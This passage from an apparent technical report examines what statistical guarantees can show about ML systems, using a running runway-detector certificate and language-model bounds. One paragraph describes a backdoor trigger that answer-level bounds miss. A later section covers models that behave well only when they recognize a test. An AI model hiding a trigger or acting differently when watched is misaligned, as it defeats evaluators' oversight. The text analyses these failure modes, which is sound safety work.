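| LLaMA 2 Chat, 7 billion weights | 4.54 | 49.1% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion weights | 6.14 | 56.2% |

(The figures for the 70-billion model come from the paper's full results. A shorter table in the paper appears to give those of the chat version instead.)

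These limits are far from trivial. For comparison, the best limit on the GPT-2 data for a Markov chain, which uses simple counts to predict each token from a fixed number of preceding ones, was 10.5 bits. The larger LLaMA model has a looser limit because its file is about ten times as large. At two bits per weight, the formula adds roughly 6 percentage points to the top-1 limit for a model with 7 billion weights and 20 points for one with 70 billion.

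The limits in bits do not imply any limit on the top-1 error. The loss is at least one bit whenever the model's first choice is wrong, so only a limit below one bit per token would also limit the top-1 error. Lotfi and colleagues instead apply the theorem directly to the top-1 error, which is already a zero-one loss.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, bound the same kind of average using a theorem that accounts for how much the loss varies. In their worked example, the training loss is about 2 nats and the bound allows a gap of up to about 1.8 more, for a total of about 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. This partly explains why large models generalize, which was their aim. But it would not usefully limit the error rate, because dividing 3.8 by ln 2 gives an upper limit above 5, and an error rate can't exceed 1.

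### Which contexts the average covers

The token-level theorem keeps every context from the text collection fixed and redraws only the next token. Lotfi and colleagues say that it does not cover data with different contexts, so it usually does not cover a new prompt from a user.

They argue that the bounded quantity is still meaningful. Many different tokens can follow the same context, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model cannot do well on redrawn tokens just by memorizing the originals. They also estimated the quantity for GPT-2 models of four sizes, using LLaMA 2 to redraw the tokens, and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. But four models from one family are weak evidence, because the larger ones tend to do better on most measures.

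The bounded average can miss a hidden instruction. Suppose someone modifies a model to give dangerous advice whenever a prompt contains a code phrase that appears nowhere in the text collection. The average does not change, because none of its contexts contains the phrase. If the rule takes 10,000 bits to store, it adds less than one part in a million to a file of 14 billion bits, so the limit on the average barely changes either.

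The theorem fits some uses better, such as antibody design. Biologists often start from a known antibody sequence and ask a model which changes to make, so the contexts can come from the training data. For the smallest antibody model in the 2024 paper, the upper bound on top-1 error was 19.4%.

### False and harmful answers

Next-token loss would not measure truth even if a bound covered new prompts. The loss compares the model's prediction with the token someone wrote, so a correct synonym counts as an error and a popular falsehood counts as a success. To show that their bounds apply to fluent models, Lotfi and colleagues print a sample from the GPT-2 model with the 7.61-bit limit. The sample is grammatical, but the medical study it describes looks invented. It lists Alzheimer's disease twice and quotes a doctor at a "Duke Center for Bioethomics and Bioengineering".

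*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes cross-entropy as a coverage metric, meaning that a model must give enough probability to everything in the reference text. A model can do that and still give a lot of probability to text nobody should write. Suppose a model writes an ordinary document half the time and a harmful one the other half. Each ordinary document keeps at least half its original probability, so its total loss rises by at most one bit. For a 1,000-token document, that is at most 0.001 bits per token, which is far too little to notice in a limit of 4.28.

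Achieving a low loss can even require a model to make false statements. If the training text gives no clue about a person's birthday, the prediction with the lowest loss spreads probability over all 365 dates, and a date sampled from it is almost always wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that models with good predictive performance should produce some falsehoods even if their training text contains none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) limits the conclusion to base models, which have been trained only to predict text. Later training can depart from cross-entropy and teach a model to say it does not know.

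A model in use also builds on text it has already generated, so small mistakes can accumulate. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a bound on next-token loss "may be less pertinent" than one on the quality of the text models generate.

### Labels, judges and reward models

Some newer bounds do concern generated answers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies models trained further with rewards from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is right. The loss depends on the reward for whole answers. Only the change to the original model has to fit in a small file, which helps keep the bound tight.

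*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error of a *judge*, a language model that evaluates the answers of another, fixed model. A low bound means the judge usually evaluates those answers correctly. The other model could still give harmful answers half the time, with the judge correctly classifying them as harmful.

All such bounds count errors against labels or other judgments that may themselves be wrong. In the running certificate, the labels come from the people who marked the runways. If the detector disagrees with their labels on at most 1% of images, and the labels are wrong on at most 2%, the detector's actual error rate is at most 3%. Developers can estimate the labels' error rate by comparing a sample of them with surveyed runway positions, but they need to divide δ between the two estimates. They could also check all 299 test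 labels against the survey and correct them, which removes the extra 2%.

A perfect score against imperfect labels can be a warning. If 2% of labels are wrong, a detector that always finds the true position would agree with all 299 labels only 0.24% of the time. A detector that agrees with all of them has probably learned the annotators' mistakes, for example by marking a taxiway as the runway in strong glare. More images labelled by the same people would not reveal the problem.

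A *reward model* learns from human judgements to score a language model's answers. Developers use these scores to choose or train for better answers, which favours the answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model is accurate on 99% of a language model's answers but gives its highest scores to the other 1%, which are bad. If the system generates 100 independent answers and returns the one with the highest score, it returns a bad answer 63% of the time. The 1% error rate is correct for answers drawn at random, but not for answers that the reward model helped to select.

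## How often a system errs versus how much harm it does

The running certificate counts all errors equally, however much harm they do. Suppose a detector errs on 1% of images. Most errors cost 1 unit, because the crew notices and corrects them, but one error in 1,000 costs 1,000,000 units. The expected harm per image is

0.01 × (0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000,000) = about 10 units.

If every error cost 1 unit, it would be 0.01 units. The error rate is 1% either way.

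The disasters occur on one image in 100,000, so a sample of 299 images contains none with probability 0.99999^299, or 99.7%. Suppose the developers remove all the minor errors and leave the disasters. The true error falls from 1% to 0.001% and the detector almost always receives its certificate, but the expected harm is still about 10 units per image.

### Counting harmful failures separately

Developers can define a second zero-one loss that counts only harmful errors. In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019) made this distinction for a neural network that moves a simulated robot towards a goal while an obstacle crosses its path. A *task failure* means the robot misses its goal but hits nothing, and any collision is a *harmful failure*. They ran 100,000 random scenarios, then 100,000 new ones after adding a *safety function*, a hand-written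 rule that limits how far away the goal given to the network can be.

| Outcome | Without the safety function | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 90.35% | 95.19% |
| Task failure | 4.18% | 4.81% |
| Harmful failure | 5.47% | 0.007% |

The total failure rate only halved, while the collision rate fell by a factor of about 700. The system collided in 7 of 100,000 new scenarios, so we can say with 95% confidence that its collision rate is at most 0.013% for scenarios drawn the same way. The designers knew where to intervene because every collision in the first batch involved a distant goal.

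Measuring harm with a separate loss does not make rare disasters easier to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that disasters occur on at most one image in 100,000, developers need to test 299,572 images without a disaster. If each disaster causes 1,000,000 units of harm, that rate still allows an expected harm of 10 units per image. Lowering the limit to 0.01 units would take about 300 million images without a disaster.

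### Weighting errors by their cost

Developers can also replace the zero-one loss with the cost of each error and bound the average cost. If no error can cost more than B, Hoeffding's inequality adds

B × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

to the average cost observed. With 299 images, 95% confidence and B = 1,000,000, this is about 70,800 units. The number of images needed for a given precision grows with the square of B, and reducing the term to 10 units takes about 15 billion images.

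When the test has no errors, a simpler argument gives a better limit. Since no image can cause more harm than B, an expected harm above 1% of B would require errors on more than 1% of images. The running certificate rules that out at 95% confidence, so it limits the expected harm to 10,000 units, which is still 1,000 times the true value in the example. Doubling the estimate of the worst case also doubles the limit, even though the detector and its test results stay the same.

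Clipping every harm at 100 units would lower the limit to 1 unit. But the expected clipped harm in the example is only 0.011 units, so clipping leaves out almost all of the 10 units of expected harm. Clipping did not cause this problem for the cross-entropy limit on the error rate, but this calculation is meant to account for the largest harms.

### Harm without a known maximum

Sometimes nobody can name a credible B. One method, which Pierre Alquier proposed in his doctoral thesis, divides each cost at a threshold C:

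cost = min(cost, C) + max(cost − C, 0).

An ordinary bound covers the average of the first part. The average of the second part, the *tail*, needs an assumption. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, assume a limit m on the *p-th moment*, which is the average of the cost raised to the power p. The tail is then at most

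m / ((p − 1) × C^(p−1)).

With a suitable C, the penalty in their bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−(p−1)/p). This rate is 1/√n for p = 2 and approaches 1/n as p grows. Limits on higher moments are stronger assumptions, but they give faster rates.

Other bounds assume more about the tail. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2023) discusses *subgaussian* losses, whose extreme values are at least as rare as those of a normal distribution, and several weaker conditions. It also describes a condition from Haddouche and colleagues (2021), who require a maximum loss for each model but let it differ between models. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) uses a similar idea for losses such as cross-entropy, where each network may have a maximum loss on a limited range of inputs even if no single maximum covers every network. Letting the maximum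 differ helps less with physical harm, because if every candidate detector could contribute to the loss of an aircraft, they all have the same maximum.

A limit M on the second moment can appear to save a lot of data. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) gives a bound that needs only such a limit. For one fixed detector, with the bound's free parameter set in advance to its best value, the expected harm is at most the average observed cost plus

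√(2M ln(1/δ) / n).

In the example, M is about 10 million. An error-free test on 299 images then gives an upper bound of 448 units on the expected harm, compared with a bound of 10,000 units when only the maximum harm is used.

However, most of this guarantee comes from the assumption. A disaster causes 1,000,000 units of harm, and the square of that is 10^12. If the average squared harm is at most 10 million, disasters can occur on at most one image in 100,000, so their expected harm is at most 10 units. This limit follows from the assumed value of M, without any testing of the detector.

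Data cannot confirm the moment assumption either. In 99.7% of samples of 299 images, no disaster appears and the measured second moment is at most 1, while the true one is about 10 million. One bound by Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues contains both a second moment measured on the training data and one that the user must assume to be finite. As with conditional coverage, adding a one-in-a-million event to D hardly ever changes a sample of 299 images, but if the event is costly enough, it can push the second moment above any limit. A very large observed cost can count against a moment assumption, but a run of small costs supports it only weakly. Developers need evidence from outside the sample, such as the value of the aircraft and the number of people it can carry.

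### Conditional value at risk and conformal risk control

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at level α is the average harm over the worst fraction α of cases. In the example, the worst 1% of images are exactly the errors, so the CVaR at 1% is 1,001 units. The CVaR at 0.001% is 1,000,000 units.

A limit on CVaR also covers groups that nobody has named. A group that makes up at least a share α of inputs can't have an average loss above the CVaR at α, because that is the average loss over the worst share α of all inputs. If at least 1% of approaches happen in snow, a limit on CVaR at 1% also limits the average loss in snow.

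Limiting the CVaR takes more data than limiting the average, because only a share α of the sample gives information about the worst cases. At α = 1%, that is about three of the 299 images. Even after a test without errors, up to 1% of images could still lead to the maximum harm, B, so the certificate does not limit the 1% CVaR to anything less than B. Like bounds on the average, CVaR bounds need a maximum harm or a condition on the tail.

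*Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and others introduced in 2022, extends conformal prediction from missed answers to other losses. It adjusts a setting until the expected loss is low enough. For the runway detector, this could be the confidence below which the software gives no marking and leaves the landing to the crew. Raising it can only reduce the harm from wrong markings. The developers choose the least cautious setting for which

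(total cost on n calibration images + B) / (n + 1) ≤ target.

If the data are exchangeable, the expected harm on a new image is then at most the target, on average over calibration sets. The added B accounts for the possibility that the next image is the worst one. With B = 1,000,000 and 299 calibration images, the lowest achievable target is about 3,333 units, even if none of those images causes harm. A target of 10 units requires at least 99,999 images. The method gives developers a principled way to balance caution against usefulness, but they still have to supply B.

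### From one image to one flight

Harm also depends on how many decisions a system makes and how its errors are spread over time. Let p be the probability of an error on one image and N the number of images in a flight.

1. The expected number of errors is N × p, whether or not the errors are independent.
2. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to 1 − e^(−Np) when p is small.
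3. Without independence, this probability can be anywhere from p up to N × p, or up to 100% if N × p is larger than 1.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) apply the second formula to software that handles 10 inputs per second. If the probability of failure on a 10-hour mission must be at most 10^−9, the probability of failure per input must be at most 2.78 × 10^−15. The 1% limit in the running certificate is 3.6 trillion times as high.

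At 10 images per second, a five-minute approach has 3,000 images, so a detector with a 1% error rate makes 30 errors per approach on average. A sensible design would not let one wrong image cause an accident. For example, the flight software could ignore a marking that suddenly jumps. Suppose an accident requires 20 wrong images in a row, or two seconds of errors. The table compares two detectors with the same 1% error rate.

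| How the errors occur | Average errors per approach | Chance of at least one error | Chance of 20 in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently on each image | 30 | Almost 100% | About 3 in 10^37 |
| On every image in 1% of approaches, and never in the rest | 30 | 1% | 1% |

With the filter, the second detector causes an accident on one approach in 100, and the first almost never does. The second would be safer if a single error caused an accident. A test on independently drawn images cannot distinguish between them, because it never includes two images from the same approach. Long runs of errors are plausible because successive images share the same weather, light and runway.

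Developers can avoid the conversion by testing whole approaches. If 299 independent approaches end without an accident, the accident rate is at most 1% per approach at 95% confidence, regardless of how errors within an approach are correlated.

Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, applied this idea to a simulated robot that navigates indoors by camera. Its original control policy avoided collisions in only about 30% of runs. They added a second network that judges from each image whether the robot can still stop safely, and made the robot stop when the predicted danger exceeds a threshold. A run can become unsafe only if the original policy would have made it unsafe and the second network misses the danger at the first unsafe moment. They bounded each probability with a Clopper–Pearson interval and multiplied the two bounds.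 With 20,000 calibration runs, they chose a threshold that limited unsafe runs to 10% at 99% confidence. The robot met this target in the experiments, but not with a fixed threshold of 0.5. The guarantee covers only the simulator, and the robot reached its goal less often because it stopped more.

### Backup systems that fail together

Independence matters just as much when engineers combine several systems. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on every answer. Each version fails once in a million executions, and the system runs once per second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × 10^−12, or roughly 10^−8 per hour. Without independence, the hourly chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

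Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that failures are independent by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this can happen even when teams never influence each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 2% of images show snow, and two detectors each fail on half of the snow images and on no others. Each detector has a 1% error rate. If their failures are independent within the snow images, both fail on 0.5% of all images, which is 50 times the 0.01% that overall independence would give.

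Testing may not reveal that versions fail together more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail at a rate of 10^−5 per hour and fail together at 10^−7 per hour. If the failures were independent, the joint rate would be about 3 × 10^−10 per hour. A 100-year test would still have about a 92% chance of recording no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the failures are independent.

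### Failure rates too low to test

Some safety requirements set failure rates far too low to verify by testing. A failure probability of 10^−9 on a 10-hour mission corresponds to an average of 10^10 hours between failures. Butler and Finelli calculate how long engineers would have to wait for the first failure.

| Copies tested at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
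| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They note that a useful statistical test would need more than one failure, and so even more time. A test that ends without a failure, like the one behind the running certificate, would have to run about three times as long as the table gives to reach 95% confidence.

Fixing bugs as testing finds them does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated how six experimental programs improved as their developers removed bugs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding just the last bug that must be removed to meet the requirement would take 45,000 to 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

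Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a Bayesian calculation. Under a prior meant to represent complete ignorance about the failure rate, software that has run for t₀ hours without failing survives another t hours with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 hours without one. For a 50% chance of surviving 10^9 hours, engineers must first observe 10^9 hours without a failure. A stronger prior would reduce the testing needed, but most of the confidence would then come from the prior, just as it came from the moment assumption earlier.

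The requirements are defensible. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at a rate of 10^−9 failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a much higher rate for each would be hard to accept.

Software may be more reliable than these results allow testing to establish. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that the failure-rate limits that testing can establish are in practice too high for critical systems such as those in avionics. Evidence from other sources can also fail. Strigini, in slides for a 2025 workshop, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, describes expensive analyses of very improbable accidents as "so often wrong".

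There is also no fixed failure rate below which testing becomes useless. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object to readers who attributed such a threshold to them. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developers can do, and faster computers have made far larger simulated tests possible. They mention a proposed British nuclear reactor whose protection system must fail at most once in 10^9 demands. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 billion simulated demands without a failure, or 35 days at 1,000 per second. The main doubts then concern the simulator and the program that checks the answers. If that program overlooks one kind of failure, the test provides no evidence that such failures are rare, even after 3 billion demands.

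## Assumptions about how the data arise

The running certificate multiplies 299 probabilities, one for each image, and applies the result to future flights. Ben-David (2012) points out in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that most statistical learning guarantees assume that the environment does not change. For the certificate, this means that the test images are independent, that they all come from one distribution, and that the images in service come from that distribution too. Each of these assumptions can fail while the other two hold.

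### Independent images

Suppose the developers take all 299 images from a video of one landing. Successive frames are so alike that the detector probably gets all of them right or all of them wrong. A detector that fails on half of all approaches would then have about a 50% chance of a perfect score. The frames are little more than one observation, and one success supports only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the error is at most 95%.

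The *effective sample size* is the number of independent examples that would be as informative as the sample. Suppose the 299 images come from 23 approaches, 13 from each, and the model gets either all or none of the images from each approach right. The effective sample size is then 23, and a perfect score limits the error to 12.2% instead of 1%.

Usually the images from one approach agree less closely than that. When developers estimate an average error rate from n images, m from each approach, the effective sample size is

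n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between errors in the same approach. With ρ = 0.5, the 299 images are worth about 43 independent ones. Taking a thousand images from each of the 23 approaches would raise this only to 46, so the developers need more approaches rather than more frames.

AI agents built on language models raise the same problem. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so standard PAC theory does not apply directly to the steps. Developers can treat each whole task as one example, as they can treat each whole approach for the detector, but then they have far fewer examples.

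### One distribution for all the images

Now suppose the images are independent, but the airline replaced the camera after the first 250. The chance of an error on image i, pᵢ, may then differ from image to image. The chance of a perfect score is the product of the (1 − pᵢ), which is at most (1 − the average of the pᵢ)^299. The certificate therefore still limits the average error over the mix of cameras in the test.

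But the aircraft now carries only the new camera. A detector might make no errors on images from the old camera but err on 3% of images from the new one. Such a detector passes the test 22% of the time, and each time the certificate is false if read as a 1% limit on the error rate with the new camera, even though δ was supposed to keep the probability of a false certificate below 5%.

### The same distribution in service

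The *total-variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. One such event is that the detector errs, so

error in service ≤ true error under D + total-variation distance.

At a distance of 5%, a limit of 1% becomes 6%, and the error can reach that limit. Suppose the detector errs on exactly 1% of images from D. The airline then replaces 5% of its approaches, all of which the detector handled correctly, with approaches to a new airport where the detector always fails. The error in service is then 6%.

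Because the distance is added to the limit, it matters most when the limit is small. If developers had shown a failure probability of at most 10^−9, a distance of one in a million would raise that limit about a thousandfold. A multiplicative assumption raises small and large limits by the same factor. If no kind of image becomes more than twice as common in service as it was under D, the error at most doubles, from 1% to 2%. But this assumption rules out every kind of image that never occurred under D, such as those from the new airport.

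The total-variation distance can also be far too pessimistic. A new camera might tint every image slightly, so that anyone could tell the old images from the new ones. The distance would then be 100%, even if the detector worked equally well with both cameras.

### What a sample can reveal

The development data contain no information about whether future flights will resemble them. Two airlines could have identical development data even if one will fly in the same conditions next year and the other will move to the Arctic. Any calculation on the data gives the same result for both, so it cannot show which airline has a valid certificate. That requires outside knowledge, such as flight schedules, or data from service.

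A permutation test can detect some changes within a sample. The developers compute a statistic, such as the difference in brightness between the first and second halves of the images, then shuffle the images many times and recompute it each time. If the images are exchangeable, the original value should rarely be extreme compared with the shuffled ones. The test can detect only changes that affect its statistic, so a test of brightness would probably miss new runway markings. A test based on the detector's errors would be useless here, because all 299 answers in the record are right and shuffling them changes nothing.

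Passing such a test does not establish independence either. Suppose the developers pick one approach at random and then draw 299 frames from it at random. The frames are exchangeable, so there is no departure from exchangeability for a permutation test to detect, but they are not independent draws from all approaches. Conformal prediction remains valid here because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note, it requires only exchangeability. Its guarantee covers the next frame drawn from the same approach. The running certificate covers all approaches, so it needs independence.

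Conversely, a test can reject exchangeability even though the guarantee almost holds. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the answer is "yes" slightly more often at even positions in the sequence than at odd ones. If the probabilities are 50.1% and 49.9%, a long enough record would almost certainly reveal the pattern, but conformal prediction would lose at most 0.4 percentage points of coverage.

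### How hard it is to learn under shift

Developers can often collect unlabelled images from the new conditions before they have any labelled ones. The most favourable case is *covariate shift*, where the mix of images changes but the correct label for each image stays the same. Even then, labelled old images and unlabelled new ones may not be enough to train a good detector.

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that this can take enormous samples. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* gives the result as follows. If there are N possible inputs, no algorithm can achieve an error of ε with confidence 1 − δ on every such problem when the labelled and unlabelled examples together number fewer than

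√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N) − 2.

This remains true even if no group of inputs is more than twice as common in the new distribution as in the old. For black-and-white images of only 10 by 10 pixels, N is 2^100. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 10^15 images. The square root appears, as in the birthday problem, because hardly any input occurs twice until a sample contains roughly √N inputs. Without such repeats, the learner cannot match new images to labelled old ones.

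*PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) disputes a common reading of this theorem, that learning under covariate shift is hard in general. The proof shows only that some problems are hard, and it does not cover problems that are easy to learn without a shift. The objection is sound. From the running certificate, the developers can conclude without any new images that the detector's error is at most 2% in the new conditions, provided no kind of image becomes more than twice as common. The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible relation between images and answers.

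Methods that assume more about this relation can do better. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour rule when the ratio between the two distributions has a known limit. The error in the new conditions is then at most about twice the lowest achievable error, plus terms that depend on the labelling rule and the number of input dimensions. Ben-David and Urner also show that unlabelled images can make up most of the large sample, so fewer images need labels.

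### Weaker assumptions and what they cost

When examples depend on one another, developers can assume that the dependence fades with time, a property called *mixing*. One measure of the remaining dependence, β(k), is the total-variation distance between the joint distribution of the past and the future from k steps ahead, and the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. Developers who use n images spaced k steps apart can treat them as independent if they add (n − 1) × β(k) to δ. With 299 images and β(k) = 0.01%, the confidence falls from 95% to about 92%.

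This approach discards all the images in between. The developers must also justify a value for β(k) from knowledge of, for example, how long weather systems last. A record of one winter gives little evidence about dependence between winters. Bensalem and colleagues list mixing bounds among the partial remedies for agents, but add that nobody has yet extended these bounds to their proposed layered safety checks, the number of which varies from run to run.

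For a known covariate shift, developers can use *weighted conformal prediction*, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. They give each calibration image a weight equal to how much more common it is in service than in the calibration data. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calibration images show snow, but 20% of approaches in service will be in snow. Each snow image then gets a weight of 10 and each other image a weight of about 0.82. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

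(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights),

which gives about 377 instead of 1,000.

Barber and colleagues stress that coverage is correct only if the weights are exactly or nearly right. Here, the developers must know the future share of snow, and snow in service must look like snow in the calibration data. Reweighting the training data can also make learning worse. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) describes pairs of tasks that look identical in the training data, where reweighting greatly improves learning in one task and badly harms it in the other.

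Barber and colleagues propose a method for shifts that nobody can describe exactly. The developers fix a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration example in advance, usually with higher weights for recent ones. For independent examples, coverage is at least

1 − α − 2 × Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the total-variation distance between the distributions of example i and the new example. If there was no shift after all, the penalty is zero. The same theorem applies to ordinary conformal prediction, with every weight equal to 1.

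One choice is to multiply the weight by a factor r, slightly below 1, for each step back in time. If the airline replaces its camera and r = 0.99, then after 300 images from the new camera the penalty is at most 0.99^300, or 4.9 percentage points, however different the old images were.

Gradual drift is harder to handle when the accepted failure rate is low. Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.01% with each image. With r = 0.99, the penalty is at most 2 percentage points, but the old images have so little total weight that, at α = 1%, the prediction region is always the whole image. With r = 0.995, the region can be smaller, but the penalty can reach 4 percentage points, so the failure rate could be as high as 5%. Developers cannot calculate the penalty from the calibration data, because it depends on the distribution of the next example.

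Barber and colleagues prove a sharper version that compares the distributions of the model's errors rather than of whole examples. This helps with the tinted camera, where every image changes but the errors may not. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces the total-variation distance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The bounds are generally tighter, but developers still have to assume a limit on the distance.

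Barber and colleagues tested their method by predicting electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999, with a coverage target of 90%. They used 3,444 time points, then repeated the experiment with the same data in random order, which makes the data points exchangeable.

| Method | Coverage in the real order | Coverage in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 85.2% | 89.9% |
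| With higher weights for recent examples | 89.0% | 90.8% |
| With such weights in model fitting too | 89.3% | 90.8% |

The comparison shows that the time order caused the loss of coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction averaged 85.2% coverage, but it fell below that for a long stretch in the middle of the period because the transfers had become more erratic. Weighting recovered most of the loss, but here the data changed gradually and the true answers kept arriving. An airline that never checks its detector's markings in service would have no recent errors to weight.

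### New test images for ImageNet

A distribution can shift even when researchers try to hold it fixed. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took the images from the same website as the originals and from a similar period, and gave paid annotators the same instructions. They then tested models from the preceding decade on the new set.

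Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9% (95% confidence interval 82.5% to 83.2%) to 72.2%. Sampling error on the new images was at most about one point, so it could not explain the drop. Researchers had also used the old test set for years to choose models, but this probably explains little of the drop, because the ranking of the models barely changed and each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level.

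*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the difference to how the earlier team had matched the difficulty of the images. That team had measured the share of annotators who agreed that an image fitted its label, using about ten annotators per image, and selected new images with the same shares as the old ones. But the pool of candidates contained many difficult images, and some of them got a high share by luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping many fair coins ten times each and picking out those that always land heads. The chosen coins look two-headed, but they would land tails about half the time if flipped again.

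Forty annotators reviewed each image, and their average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, compared with 71% and 73% in the original measurements. After correcting for this bias, only an estimated 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained.

The correction lowers the models' estimated error rate, but the confidence interval still can't be relied on for new images, because a flaw in image selection that experts initially missed changed the error rate by far more than the interval's width. An airline that collects new runway images has less control over the conditions in which they are taken than these researchers had.

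### Systems that change their own data

A detector can also cause a shift itself. Suppose the developers record the test images while human pilots keep the aircraft on the centreline, where the detector errs on 0.5% of images. In service, the detector steers, so each error pushes the aircraft off the centreline and each correct output brings it back. The test contained almost no images taken off the centreline, where the detector errs 90% of the time.

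Let e be the long-run error rate in service. The aircraft is off the centreline after each error, so

e = 0.005 × (1 − e) + 0.9 × e,

which gives e = 4.8%. The certificate is true for the images that human pilots produce, but the error in service is almost ten times as high as in the test. More images from human pilots would not reveal this. The developers need to test the detector while it steers, in a simulator or with a safety pilot, and count whole approaches.

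Language-model agents create similar loops when they edit files, send messages or use tools, because the results become part of their later input. A language model may also behave differently in a test because the inputs contain cues that it is being tested. Its weights stay the same, but real inputs lack those cues.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, measured a rise in this *evaluation awareness* from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental run. The effect on a bound depends on what a model does when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model recognizes a share r of test prompts, always behaves well when it does, and never mistakes a real user for a test. Suppose also that the test prompts otherwise match real ones, and that testing has given an upper bound of 1% on the rate of harmful answers.

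| Share of test prompts recognized | Limit for real use if recognition is unrelated to harm | Limit for real use in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02% | 3% |
| 20.6% | 1.26% | 21.6% |
| 90% | 10% | 91% |

The middle column is 1% divided by 1 − r. In the last column, the model recognizes as tests exactly those prompts that would otherwise lead to harmful answers, so the limit is 1% plus r. This case matters because prompts that tempt a model to misbehave may also be the ones that look most like tests. Measured values of r may be too low, because researchers can count only the recognition they detect. More test prompts of the same kind would not solve the problem, but developers could make tests harder to distinguish from real use or check a random sample of real conversations.

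### Checked proofs and unchecked premises

Checking the proof of a generalization bound by computer does not make the bound's assumptions true. *Certifying the True Error* (Bagnall and Stewart, 2019) presents MLCERT, a system that proves bounds in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The paper applies MLCERT to small neural networks that recognize handwritten digits, using 240,000 training images and 40,000 test images.

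| Network | Accuracy on test images | Guaranteed accuracy, from training images | Guaranteed accuracy, from test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit weights | 92.6% | 77% | 91% |
| 16-bit weights | 95.7% | 53% | 94% |

The guarantees hold with a δ of one in a billion. Checking proofs in Coq is valuable because published proofs can contain mistakes. Than and Phan's proof, for example, appears to rely on a step that would fail in Coq.

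In MLCERT, however, the independence of the images is a premise of the theorem. Coq verifies that the bound follows from this premise, but cannot check who wrote the digits or how they were collected. Bagnall and Stewart acknowledge that their guarantees do not rule out poisoned training data, interference with sampling or a shift in deployment. A small program outside the proof also feeds the images to the network, and another script counts the correct answers. If that script miscounts, the bound is calculated from the wrong accuracy.

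Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, describe assumptions as the bridge between a guarantee about a model and one about a real system. The guarantee holds in the world only if the model and its data satisfy the theorem and the real system and its surroundings satisfy the assumptions. One of their examples is the assumption of no distribution shift, which concerns the development data and the operating environment together.

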